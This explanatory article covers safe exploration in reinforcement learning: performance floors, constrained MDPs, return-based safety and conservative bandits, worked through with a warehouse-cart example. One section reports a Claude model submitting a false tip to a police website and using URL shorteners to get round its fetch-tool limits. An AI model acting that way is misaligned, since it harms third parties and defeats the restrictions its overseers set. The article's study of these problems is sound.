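# Safe exploration in online reinforcement learning: improving a policy without losing safe performance

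## Reinforcement learning and the risk of trying new behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was. Nobody tells it the right action, so it has to try different ones, and some will turn out badly. A bad trial in a video game only loses a few points, but one on a system that people already rely on, such as a production line or a fleet of delivery vehicles, has real consequences, and the agent may need thousands of trials.

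Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent continue learning in such a place while keeping its behaviour acceptable. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning agents, poses the problem of building agents that respect safety constraints both during the initial learning period and in normal operation. "Acceptable" can be defined in several ways. The example below uses a simple definition, that average performance must not fall below a set level.

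### States, actions and returns

In a simple example, a cart carries parcels across a warehouse in shifts of 20 steps. The cart's *state* at each step is whether its battery is full, low or dead. It has two *actions*, carrying a parcel and recharging. Carrying a parcel with a full battery delivers it, for a *reward* of 1, and leaves the battery low half the time. With a low battery, the cart delivers the parcel with probability 0.8. Otherwise the battery dies and the cart stands still for the rest of the shift. Recharging fills the battery but earns no reward.

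A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent usually knows which states and actions exist but has to learn the probabilities and rewards, or learn to act well without them.

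A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. "Carry when the battery is full, and when it is low recharge nine times out of ten" is a policy. Running a policy for one shift, or *episode*, produces a *trajectory*, the record of what happened: full, carry, 1, low, recharge, 0, full, and so on to the end. The *return* of the episode is its total reward. Many authors discount it, so that a reward counts for less the later it comes, and it often helps to rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, do both:

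$$R(\tau) = \frac{\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right) - R_-}{R_+ - R_-}$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $R_-$ and $R_+$ are lower and upper bounds on the discounted sum. For the cart, with no discounting, the bounds are 0 and 20 parcels, so a shift with 12 deliveries has a return of 0.60. A policy's *performance*, $\rho(\pi)$, is its expected return, the average over all the trajectories it might produce.

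A real warehouse has aisles, people and other carts, and far too many states to list. Suppose from here on that the cart's current program, the *baseline policy*, delivers 12 parcels in an average shift, which gives it an expected return of 0.60. The owner will accept a loss of up to a tenth while the cart learns. This sets a *performance floor* of 0.54, and no policy with a lower expected return may run. Some policies have an expected return of 0.80, or 16 parcels a shift, but nobody knows yet what they are. The floor applies to the expected return, so one unlucky shift of 8 parcels under the baseline does not breach it.

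### How learners explore

An agent that always does what has worked best so far can get stuck. Suppose the cart tries a policy whose true value is 0.80, but by chance it delivers only 10 parcels that day. The record shows 0.50 for the new policy and 0.60 for the baseline, so the agent drops the new policy and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. To improve reliably, the agent must sometimes do things that look worse than the best it knows, which is called *exploration*. Following the best current estimate is called *exploitation*.

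The simplest way to explore is *epsilon-greedy*. At each step, the agent picks a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the best estimated value. It therefore tries every action repeatedly in each state that it keeps reaching.

Optimistic methods are more deliberate. They give each option the highest value that the data still allow and then choose the option that looks best. For a choice among a few options with returns between 0 and 1, the usual rule computes an *upper confidence bound* for each option $a$:

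$$\bar{x}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar{x}_a$ is the option's average return so far, $n_a$ the number of times the agent has tried it, and $t$ the number of trials of all options together. The second term is large for options with little data. Suppose the cart has run its baseline 500 times, for an average of 0.60, and some new policy 5 times, for an average of 0.20. The bounds come to about 0.76 and 1.78, so the rule picks the new policy. If that policy's average stays at 0.20, the rule picks it 36 times in a row before the baseline's bound is the higher one. R-MAX, a well-known algorithm for MDPs, applies the same idea to states and actions: it treats whatever it has not tried often enough as if it paid the maximum reward, and plans its way there. Optimism sends the agent towards the parts of the system it knows least about.

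Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed an alternative whose basic idea dates from 1933. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be facing. Before each episode, it updates that distribution on the data so far, draws one MDP at random from it, and works out the best policy for that MDP, which it then follows for the whole episode. The agent therefore runs each policy with roughly the probability it assigns to that policy being the best, regardless of how bad the policy would be if that belief were wrong. Suppose the agent gives a new policy a 10% chance of being worth 0.80 and a 90% chance of being worth 0.20, while the baseline is known to be worth 0.60. The new policy's expected return is only 0.26, yet the agent runs it in a tenth of episodes until the data change these probabilities,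 which would happen soon because 0.80 and 0.20 are so far apart.

A fourth method suits policies with adjustable numbers, called parameters, such as neural networks. The agent adds random noise to the parameters and follows the resulting policy. If the noise stays fixed for an episode, the agent's behaviour changes consistently, whereas epsilon-greedy produces isolated random actions.

### Regret

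Researchers usually judge these strategies by *regret*, the total return that the agent loses during learning compared with running the best policy $\pi^*$ from the start. Over $K$ episodes, with policy $\pi_k$ running in episode $k$,

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( \rho(\pi^*) - \rho(\pi_k) \right)$$

Osband and colleagues proved that the expected regret of posterior sampling grows no faster than $\tau S \sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $\tau$ is the length of an episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $T$ is the total number of time steps. Because $\sqrt{T}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The expectation is taken over the agent's starting beliefs about the MDP, so the bound covers the average case under those beliefs but not the worst case.

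A learner can have low regret and still perform terribly early on. Suppose one cart spends its first 100 shifts on policies worth 0.20 and then runs a policy worth 0.80 from then on. Its regret reaches 100 × 0.60 = 60 and stays there. A second cart keeps to the baseline and adds 0.20 to its regret every shift. The two carts have equal regret after 300 shifts, but after 1,000 the second cart's regret is 200. Measured by regret, the first cart is clearly the better learner, but it delivered only about 4 parcels per shift for its first 100 shifts, far below the floor. If the warehouse loses its customers during those shifts, it won't benefit from the cart's later performance.

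### Why this is unsafe on a live system

Even when $\varepsilon$ is small, epsilon-greedy is likely to take at least one random action over a long episode. With 5% random actions and 20 steps, the probability of an episode with no random action is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so about 64% of episodes contain at least one.

The effect of these random actions on performance depends on how much damage one wrong action can do. Suppose one random action in four ruins the whole shift, for a return of 0, and the others do no harm. The cart then gets through a shift unharmed with probability $0.9875^{20}$, about 0.78, and the baseline's performance drops from 0.60 to 0.47. To stay above 0.54, the owner would have to keep $\varepsilon$ to about 2%, which leaves the cart two random actions in every five shifts. At that rate, it will take a very long time to find a policy with performance 0.80, especially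 if that policy requires several unusual actions in a row.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that most exploration methods ignore the risk of actions, and note that a helicopter learning to hover by epsilon-greedy may crash constantly. They also point out that an agent that learns only from its own experience has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad, even if it chooses its random actions more cleverly. If the agent cannot leave that state, as after a crash, it learns this too late. The agent therefore needs some outside knowledge, for instance from a teacher or a policy that already works.

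*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, warns that more sophisticated exploration strategies could do more harm than random actions. Posterior sampling, for example, follows one coherent plan for a long time, so a bad plan can take the agent far in the wrong direction. A bad random action lasts only one step, and the policy's next action may well undo it.

Engineers often hand-code rules to keep an agent safe. For example, a helicopter's software can override the learned policy with a fixed climbing manoeuvre whenever the ground is too close. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, but that probably no one could list every failure in advance for an agent running a power grid.

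### Single actions and whole policies

Epsilon-greedy and R-MAX explore by changing what the agent does in particular states. Cohen and colleagues call this exploration at the "state" level and contrast it with exploration at the policy level, where the agent picks one complete policy from a set and runs it unaltered. Posterior sampling and parameter noise held fixed for an episode also run complete policies, but neither checks the policy before running it.

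The difference matters for safety because one can estimate a complete policy's performance from old trajectories, by reweighting them, and compare it with the floor before the policy runs. Scattered unusual actions are harder to check because their effect depends on the states in which they occur. One could treat "the baseline plus 5% random actions" as a policy and test that, but in the example above it would fail. Cohen and colleagues object that a policy with good performance can contain only limited randomness, and so can explore only a little. They propose running several different policies that have each passed a test. This requires several such policies to exist, which they expect is usually the case in complex problems.

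An agent also needs a chance to test a new policy before acting on it. One that learns *online* in the strict sense has no such chance, because it updates its policy after every step or episode and immediately acts on the new version. At the other extreme, an agent can learn from a fixed set of recorded data and use the live system only when it has finished. Learning then puts nothing at risk, but if the data include no trips down a certain aisle, the agent cannot learn what is there. Much of the work on safe improvement falls between these extremes. The agent runs one or more policies for a batch of episodes, uses the batch to propose new policies, checks them, runs the ones that pass, and repeats. Cohen and colleagues define their problem over rounds of this kind. They seek the largest gain over the initial policy after a limited number of rounds, where every policy that runs must stay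 above the floor with a chosen probability in each round.

### Where the problem came from

Control engineers studied learning on a running system, under the name dual control, well before reinforcement learning researchers did. In dual control theory, a good controller includes a term for caution, which allows for errors in its model, and a term for probing, which accepts some risk now in return for better data. Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (1997) brought the caution term into reinforcement learning. His typical case was a production line that runs conservatively, whose managers want it to respond faster but cannot risk losing much output while the controller learns. His algorithm already alternates between running a policy and improving it. It runs the existing controller, fits a model to the data, computes a new policy that allows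 for the model's uncertainty, runs that policy, and repeats.

Schneider tested a cautious planner on a simulated cart that had to travel quickly to a target without dropping a pole balanced on top. A planner that treated its model as fully accurate dropped the pole when the cart started 17 units from the target. Given the same 50 data points, the cautious planner reached the target on its first attempt, with a cost of 12,393. Its next two attempts had costs of 7,114 and 6,270, and it never dropped the pole. The result comes from one simulated task and does not guarantee that the next policy will be safe.

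Perkins and Barto (2002) wrote in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms of the time did not guarantee performance during learning, and that exploratory actions could worsen the performance of even an agent that had begun to do well. They therefore let the agent switch only among controllers designed so that any sequence of switches is safe.

In 2015, García and Fernández sorted safe reinforcement learning methods into two families. Some change the objective to account for risk as well as expected return, and others keep the objective and change how the agent explores. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration among its practical research problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. It gives the example of a cleaning robot that tries out faster ways to mop but should not put the mop in an electrical outlet. *The Ethics of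 Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats this example. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) covers later theory and applications, along with single-agent and multi-agent benchmarks.

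## What it can mean for a learner to perform safely

The cart's owner calls a policy safe if its expected return is at least 0.54. Another owner might care more about avoiding harm to people in the aisles or damage to the cart. A policy can be safe in one of these senses but dangerous in another, and guaranteeing each kind of safety requires different knowledge.

### Floors, forbidden states and cost limits

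The *performance floor*, written $\rho_-$, requires $\rho(\pi) \ge \rho_-$ for every policy $\pi$ that runs, but it does not restrict how the policy gets its return. A cart policy with a return of 0.80 meets the floor even if it drives the cart through an aisle full of people.

A rule about *forbidden states* names a set of states $F$ that the agent must never enter:

$$\Pr(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \mid \pi) = 0$$

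If $F$ includes "moving fast near a person", this rule protects the people in the aisle. However, a cart that sits on its charger for the whole shift also satisfies it, with a return of 0. In a random environment, a probability of zero may be impossible to achieve, so the designer may have to accept a small probability. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies the rule to state-action pairs and lets the agent try only pairs that it already knows to be safe.

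A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, attaches a second number to each step. Besides the reward $r_t$, the agent receives a cost $c_t$, and the designer sets a limit $b$ on the expected total cost. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) gives the standard definition:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \rho(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right] \le b$$

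where $\rho(\pi)$ is the expected return, with rewards discounted by the same factor $\gamma$ as costs.

There can be several costs, each with its own limit, as in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). The cart could have one limit for near misses with people and another for damaged parcels.

A CMDP can express both of the simpler notions. A cost of 1 for each entry into a set of states, with $b = 0$, forbids those states. A cost of 1 for each step without a delivery can impose the cart's floor. The floor of 0.54 means 10.8 deliveries in 20 steps, so the limit is 9.2. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) treats learning under a performance floor as a special case of a CMDP. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024)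 reviews many more formulations and the mathematical relations between them.

The limit has to be on the same scale as the cost, which is easy to get wrong. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* notes that many tasks set the limit as an undiscounted total per episode, even though the definition discounts costs. Suppose the owner tolerates 0.5 damaged parcels per shift, but the agent discounts costs with $\gamma = 0.9$. If damage is equally likely at each of the 20 steps, the discounted total is only 44% of the plain total. A policy could then damage 1.14 parcels per shift, more than twice what the owner tolerates, and still meet the limit.

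### A high average and a rare catastrophe

Suppose a policy delivers 16 parcels in most shifts, for a return of 0.80, but in the others it drives into the shelving and delivers nothing, for a return of 0. This policy can crash in up to 32% of shifts and still meet the floor of 0.54.

One fix is to give a crash a large negative reward. If a crash counts as −1,000 parcels, the same floor of 10.8 parcels allows a crash in only about one shift in 195. But the range of possible returns also grows from 20 parcels to 1,020. When returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the baseline scores 0.992 and a policy that delivers 16 parcels scores 0.996, so they are much harder to distinguish with a test that relies on that range. The data may also contain no crashes, since a policy that crashes in 1% of shifts, about twice the new limit, has a 37% chance of completing 100 shifts without one.

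A cost limit lets the designer treat crashes separately from deliveries, but the standard CMDP limits only the average cost. A policy that does 1 unit of damage in every shift has an expected cost of 1, and so does one that does 100 units in one shift out of 100 and none in the rest. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that some formulations replace the expected cost with a measure of risk such as *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. Over the worst 5% of shifts, CVaR is 1 for the steady policy and 20 for the erratic one. Gu and colleagues' review also includes probabilistic constraints, which could, for example, limit the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds 10. Such a constraint would not distinguish a cost of 11 from one of 1,000.

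The average return of one episode also leaves out the effect on later episodes. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where someone destroys the robot with probability 0.01 on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe route 80, so a learner that maximises the average per trip picks the direct route. On that route, the robot completes 99 deliveries on average before someone destroys it, for a total of 8,910 points. On the safe route, the robot passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

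A floor of 80 points per trip would allow both routes. The 89-point average assumes that a new robot is available for every trip. This average may be fine for an owner who has a thousand robots and can replace them cheaply, but it is the wrong one for an owner with a single robot.

### States with no way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines safety by whether the agent can return. Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment *ergodic* if some policy leads from any state to any other, or informally if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most exploration algorithms, including R-MAX, assume ergodicity, because seeking out unfamiliar states is reasonable only if the agent can always return. They object that most physical systems would break before exploring much, and a crashed helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own.

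A guarantee that the agent can always return would usually be too strict, because some unlucky sequence of events could break almost any system. They therefore ask for a chosen probability of return. Someone may recall the agent at a random time $T$, when it is in state $S_T$. An exploring policy $\pi_o$ is safe at level $p$ if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that would then bring the agent back to its home state $s_0$ with probability at least $p$:

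$$\exists\, \pi_r : \quad \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}^{P}_{s_0, \pi_o}\left[ \Pr\nolimits^{P}_{S_T, \pi_r}(\text{reach } s_0) \right] \ge p$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's belief about which MDP it is in, and $P$ stands for the transition probabilities of an MDP drawn from that belief. (Moldovan and Abbeel write the level as $\delta$, but it is a probability of success, not an error rate.)

Moldovan and Abbeel defend the complexity of this definition with counter-examples to three simpler ones. One simpler definition just forbids dangerous states. In their example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap, so a rule that either forbids or allows the shared state is wrong about one of them. Safety also depends on the number of visits. If the cart has a 2% chance of falling off a ramp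 each time it crosses, it can cross 11 times and still have an 80% chance of being able to return, but a twelfth crossing brings that chance below 80%.

Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety requires a single return policy that works well enough across all the MDPs the agent still considers possible. If the agent knows that a place has an exit but not whether the exit is up or to the left, they count entering that place as unsafe, even though a way back exists.

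Finally, checking safety in a single model that averages over the agent's uncertainty can overstate how safe a policy is. Suppose a cart is behind a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so a cart that tries ten times gets out with probability 0.999, when in fact it has a 50% chance of being stuck for good.

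Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any safe policy exists under this definition is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. They replace the condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently, which keeps the guarantee but rules out some safe policies. The definition also covers only the agent's ability to return, so a cart that knocks someone over can still satisfy it if the cart can drive home.

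### Harm that the reward leaves out

An agent can also do harm that its designers never wrote into the reward, the costs or the list of forbidden states. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of harms that are difficult to specify in advance. It describes unintended actions by the company's AI model Claude on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. These actions did not occur in a test of a safe-exploration method, so they are not evidence for or against any such method.

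In July 2026, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it filled out a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

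Each notion of safety could have missed the problem in this task. If the reward had counted completed tasks, the false tip would have counted as a success and raised the return. A cost limit would have helped only if someone had thought to assign a cost to false tips. The agent might even have passed a test of whether it can return to its starting state, because a browser can go back to its starting page while the tip stays in the police records. Catching the problem would require a description of the state that includes the police and their time.

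Some of the other failures were different because Claude got around a restriction that was already in place. It used URL shortening services to bypass limits in its tool for fetching webpages, and it worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Forbidding one route to an outcome does little if the agent can find another. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

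### Comparing a learner with its baseline

Even if the reward captures everything that matters, a learner's performance is harder to define than a policy's, because the learner keeps changing its policy. In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) compare four ways to require that a learner never do much worse than a baseline policy $\pi_b$. Each requirement must hold at every time $t$ and allows a loss of a fraction $\alpha$, which is 0.1 for the cart.

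They start from the simpler *bandit* problem, where each action has a fixed expected reward and does not affect what happens next, so one can add up the expected rewards of the chosen actions. In an MDP, an action can be harmless in itself but lead to a state where even the baseline does badly. For example, suppose the cart runs continuously, without shifts, and the baseline delivers 0.60 parcels per step.

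**Long-run average reward.** Every policy has a *gain* $g^\pi$, the average reward per step that it would earn if it ran forever. One could require

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} g^{\pi_i} \ge (1-\alpha)\, t\, g^{\pi_b}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the policy in use at step $i$. But a policy may take a long time to reach its long-run average. Suppose several policies have a gain of 0.80, but each first has to drive the cart for 15 steps to a different part of the warehouse. A learner that switches between them every 15 steps satisfies the condition easily and never delivers a parcel.

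**Realised reward.** One could instead count the rewards $r_i$ that the learner actually receives, and compare them with the rewards $r_i^b$ that the baseline obtains:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_t \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\left(r_1^b + r_2^b + \cdots + r_t^b\right)$$

An owner would probably like this condition best, but no learner can guarantee it, because even the optimal policy can break it by chance. If the optimal policy delivers 8 parcels in its first 20 steps, when the baseline would have delivered 12, it falls short of the required 10.8. One could add an allowance for luck, but Garcelon and colleagues point out that it would have to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. If the number of deliveries in 20 steps has a standard deviation of 4, the standard deviation of the total is about 40 parcels after 100 such periods and 400 after 10,000. The learner could therefore fall further behind in total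 as time passes, even though the allowance per period shrinks.

**Expectation over the algorithm.** Taking expectations on both sides removes the luck:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathfrak{A}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\right] \ge (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\right]$$

Both sides start from the same state. The left side averages over every possible run of the learning algorithm $\mathfrak{A}$. In another run, the cart would have seen different data and so chosen different policies. The agent gets only one run, which is not enough to estimate this average. It could build a model of the environment from its data and replay the whole algorithm in the model many times. Garcelon and colleagues reject this because it would take too much computation and because the model's errors add up over $t$ steps. The model improves with more data, but not fast enough to stop the total error from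 growing.

Another reason for an owner to dislike this condition is that it averages over runs. Suppose 43% of runs get stuck on policies worth 0.20 and the rest find policies worth 0.80. The average is 0.542, so the algorithm meets the condition, but an owner with one cart has a 43% chance of ending up with a policy worth only 0.20.

**Expectation given the policies played.** Garcelon and colleagues settle on a condition that takes the sequence of policies $\mu_t = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_t)$ as fixed and averages only over what might have happened while they ran:

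$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\middle|\, \mu_t\right] \ge (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\middle|\, \pi_b\right]$$

The learner is not to blame for an unlucky delivery, but it is responsible for the policies that it picked in this run. Since those policies depend on random data, the condition can hold only with high probability. The agent can check it from the data it has, because it knows which policies it ran and can estimate what they were worth. With the cart's shifts restored, the condition becomes a simple sum over $k$ episodes:

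$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \rho(\pi_j) \ge (1-\alpha)\, k\, \rho(\pi_b)$$

Without episodes, the learner has to be more careful, because going back to the baseline may not repair a bad stretch right away. The cart may be at the far end of the warehouse with a low battery, where the baseline earns less than usual. Garcelon and colleagues therefore assume for this case that every policy gets from any state to any other in a finite expected time. This is a stricter form of ergodicity than Moldovan and Abbeel's, which only requires that some policy leads back from each state. If a cart with a dead battery could call a technician, it would have a way back, but a policy that never calls would still violate the stricter assumption. Garcelon and colleagues' guarantee therefore does not extend to systems that an agent can break permanently.

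### The running total and each single episode

The sum over episodes has a loophole because good episodes can offset bad ones. If the cart runs its baseline for 100 shifts, it accumulates 60 units of expected return, but the condition requires only 54. It can then run a policy worth 0 for 11 shifts in a row, because the requirement after 111 shifts is 59.94. Many algorithms rely on building up surplus return and using it later.

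Li and colleagues close the loophole by applying the floor to every episode:

$$\Pr\left(\rho(\pi_k) \ge \rho_- \text{ for all } k = 1, \dots, K\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Savings from earlier shifts don't count, so the cart must never run a policy worth 0. This seems much closer to what the owner wants, though how much it slows learning is a separate question. The floor still applies to an expected return, so a policy that breaks a robot in one episode out of 100 can meet the floor in every episode. Li and colleagues therefore claim too much when they argue that a floor in every episode has a physical meaning, such as ensuring that a robot suffers no damage while it learns to walk.

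The same loophole exists for cost limits. If the limit is 1 and the agent alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 2, its total excess is zero after every pair of episodes, although it breaks the limit half the time. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls these "error cancellations" and distinguishes two ways to add up violations over $K$ episodes, where $J_c(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$:

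$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(J_c(\pi_k) - b\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left(0,\; J_c(\pi_k) - b\right)$$

Unlike the sum on the right, the sum on the left lets safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) gives an example with one state and three actions where the violations cancel out in the left sum but grow in proportion to $K$ in the right sum. This can happen even when the agent has complete knowledge of the problem, so the paper concludes that the sum on the left is the wrong notion of safety during learning.

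Even a good bound on the right-hand sum allows some violations. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that at most about $\sqrt{K}/\epsilon$ episodes exceed the limit by $\epsilon$ or more, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, at most 1,000 of 10,000 episodes exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, and at most 10,000 of a million do. The share of such episodes shrinks towards zero, which is reassuring for a system that will run for years, but most of the harm may come early.

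### One update and the whole of learning

Li and colleagues' guarantee covers all $K$ episodes with a total error rate of $\delta$. Cohen and colleagues instead allow an error rate of $\delta$ in each round of policy improvement, which can be a much weaker guarantee over many rounds. If each round independently has a 5% chance of deploying a policy below the floor, the chance of deploying at least one such policy reaches 92% after 50 rounds.

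Actual failure rates may be lower, since $\delta$ is only an upper limit. To guarantee a total error rate of at most 5% over 50 rounds, the owner can set $\delta = 0.001$ in each. This works even if the rounds are not independent, because the probability that at least one round fails is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. If the number of rounds has no limit, the owner can allow $0.05/(k(k+1))$ in round $k$, because these amounts never add up to more than 0.05. Later policies then have to pass increasingly strict tests, which require more data.

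The better guarantee depends on the consequences of a failure. A 5% chance of failure per round may be acceptable if a policy below the floor loses a few parcels and the owner notices within a day. If one failure could close the warehouse, only the total chance of failure across all rounds matters.

| Notion of safety | What it permits | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on a policy's expected return | Rare catastrophes; any harm outside the reward | A lower estimate of the policy's return before it runs |
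| No forbidden states | A return of zero; harm outside the list | The full list, and which actions can lead to those states |
| Limit on expected cost (CMDP) | Rare but very large costs; harm with no cost attached | A cost for each harm, and an estimate of each policy's total cost |
| Limit on cost in the worst episodes (CVaR) | Harm with no cost attached | The same, with enough data on rare episodes |
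| Ability to return home | A return of zero; harm to others along the way | A belief about the transitions, and one return policy that works across it |
| Long-run average reward close to the baseline's | Long stretches with no reward after each change of policy | The gain of each policy and of the baseline |
| Realised reward close to the baseline's | No shortfall beyond the allowed fraction, but no learner can guarantee this | What the baseline would have earned |
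| Expectation over the algorithm | Terrible runs, if other runs go well | The results of many runs |
| Expectation given the policies played, as a running total | Very bad episodes after a series of good ones | Estimates for the baseline and for all policies played so far |
| Floor in every episode | Bad luck and rare catastrophes under a policy with a good average | A lower estimate for every policy before it runs |
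| Error rate per update | A growing chance of at least one failure | A test for each new policy |
| Error rate over the whole of learning | One or more failures, with total probability up to $\delta$ | The number of updates, or a schedule for dividing $\delta$ among them |

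## What a performance floor costs in learning speed

A learner that must keep its performance above a floor cannot try some policies it would otherwise explore, so it learns more slowly. The slowdown depends on how far the baseline lies above the floor and on whether the floor applies to the running total or to every episode. In the simplest case, the slowdown is a fixed number of extra episodes, however long the learner runs.

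### Saving up for exploration

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They treat this as a bandit problem. Choosing among complete cart policies is also a bandit problem if the cart starts every shift in the same state.

The learner keeps a *budget*, the amount by which its total expected return so far exceeds the floor:

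$$B_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left( \rho(\pi_j) - \rho_- \right)$$

The running total meets the floor as long as $B_k$ never becomes negative. Each shift under the baseline adds 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.06 to the cart's budget, and a shift under a policy worth 0 subtracts 0.54. The cart therefore needs nine baseline shifts to build up enough budget for one exploratory shift that might earn nothing. A policy worth 0.20 would subtract only 0.34 per shift, and one worth 0.80 would add 0.26, but a new policy's value is not known in advance.

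Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, deals with this by assuming the worst performance consistent with the data. In each round, it finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound, as an ordinary optimistic learner would. It then adds up the *lower* confidence bounds for everything it has run so far and for the new choice, and compares the sum with the floor. If the sum meets the floor, the algorithm runs the new choice. Otherwise, it runs the baseline, which adds a little to its margin above the floor.

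Suppose the cart tries a new policy whose average return is always exactly 0.80. A simple 95% lower bound after $n$ trials, for returns between 0 and 1, is

$$0.80 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

or 0 if that is negative. After one trial, the bound is 0, so the trial costs the full 0.54 on paper even though it went well. After six trials, the bound is 0.30 and the total shortfall is 1.44, which takes 24 baseline shifts to cover. From then on, each further trial raises the guaranteed total by more than 0.54, so the policy starts to pay back its debt. Conservative UCB needs somewhat wider bounds than this, because they have to hold for all options at all times, and so it would save for longer.

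### Why the extra cost can stay fixed

The same reasoning applies to a learner that explores many policies. Suppose over $m$ exploratory episodes it loses at most $C\sqrt{m}$ compared with always running the best policy, where $C$ depends on the size of the problem. For a bandit, $C$ is roughly the square root of the number of options, so take $C = 5$ for a cart with 25 policies. Let $\Delta$ be the *gap* between the best policy and the baseline, here 0.20, and let $\kappa$ be the *allowance*, the distance from the baseline down to the floor, here 0.06.

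The exploratory episodes earn at least $0.80m - 5\sqrt{m}$ in total, while the floor demands $0.54m$. The shortfall is therefore at most

$$C\sqrt{m} - (\Delta + \kappa)\,m$$

This rises at first, reaches its highest value of $C^2 / 4(\Delta + \kappa)$, and then falls, because $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{m}$. For the cart, the highest value is about 24, after some 92 exploratory shifts. At 0.06 per baseline shift, it takes about 400 baseline shifts to cover, and each of those loses 0.20 compared with the best policy. In general, the baseline episodes add a regret of

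$$\frac{C^2 \Delta}{4\kappa(\Delta + \kappa)}$$

which is about 80 for the cart. Without a floor, the regret after 10,000 shifts could reach 500. With the floor, it could reach about 570. After a million shifts, the figures are 5,000 and 5,080, so the floor has become almost free.

How the learner saves greatly affects its regret. Wu and colleagues compare Conservative UCB with a naive method, BudgetFirst, which runs the baseline until it has saved enough to cover the worst possible loss over the whole planned run. For 10,000 shifts, BudgetFirst would have to save 500, which takes 8,333 baseline shifts. BudgetFirst multiplies the ordinary regret by about $1/\kappa$, whereas Conservative UCB adds a separate term.

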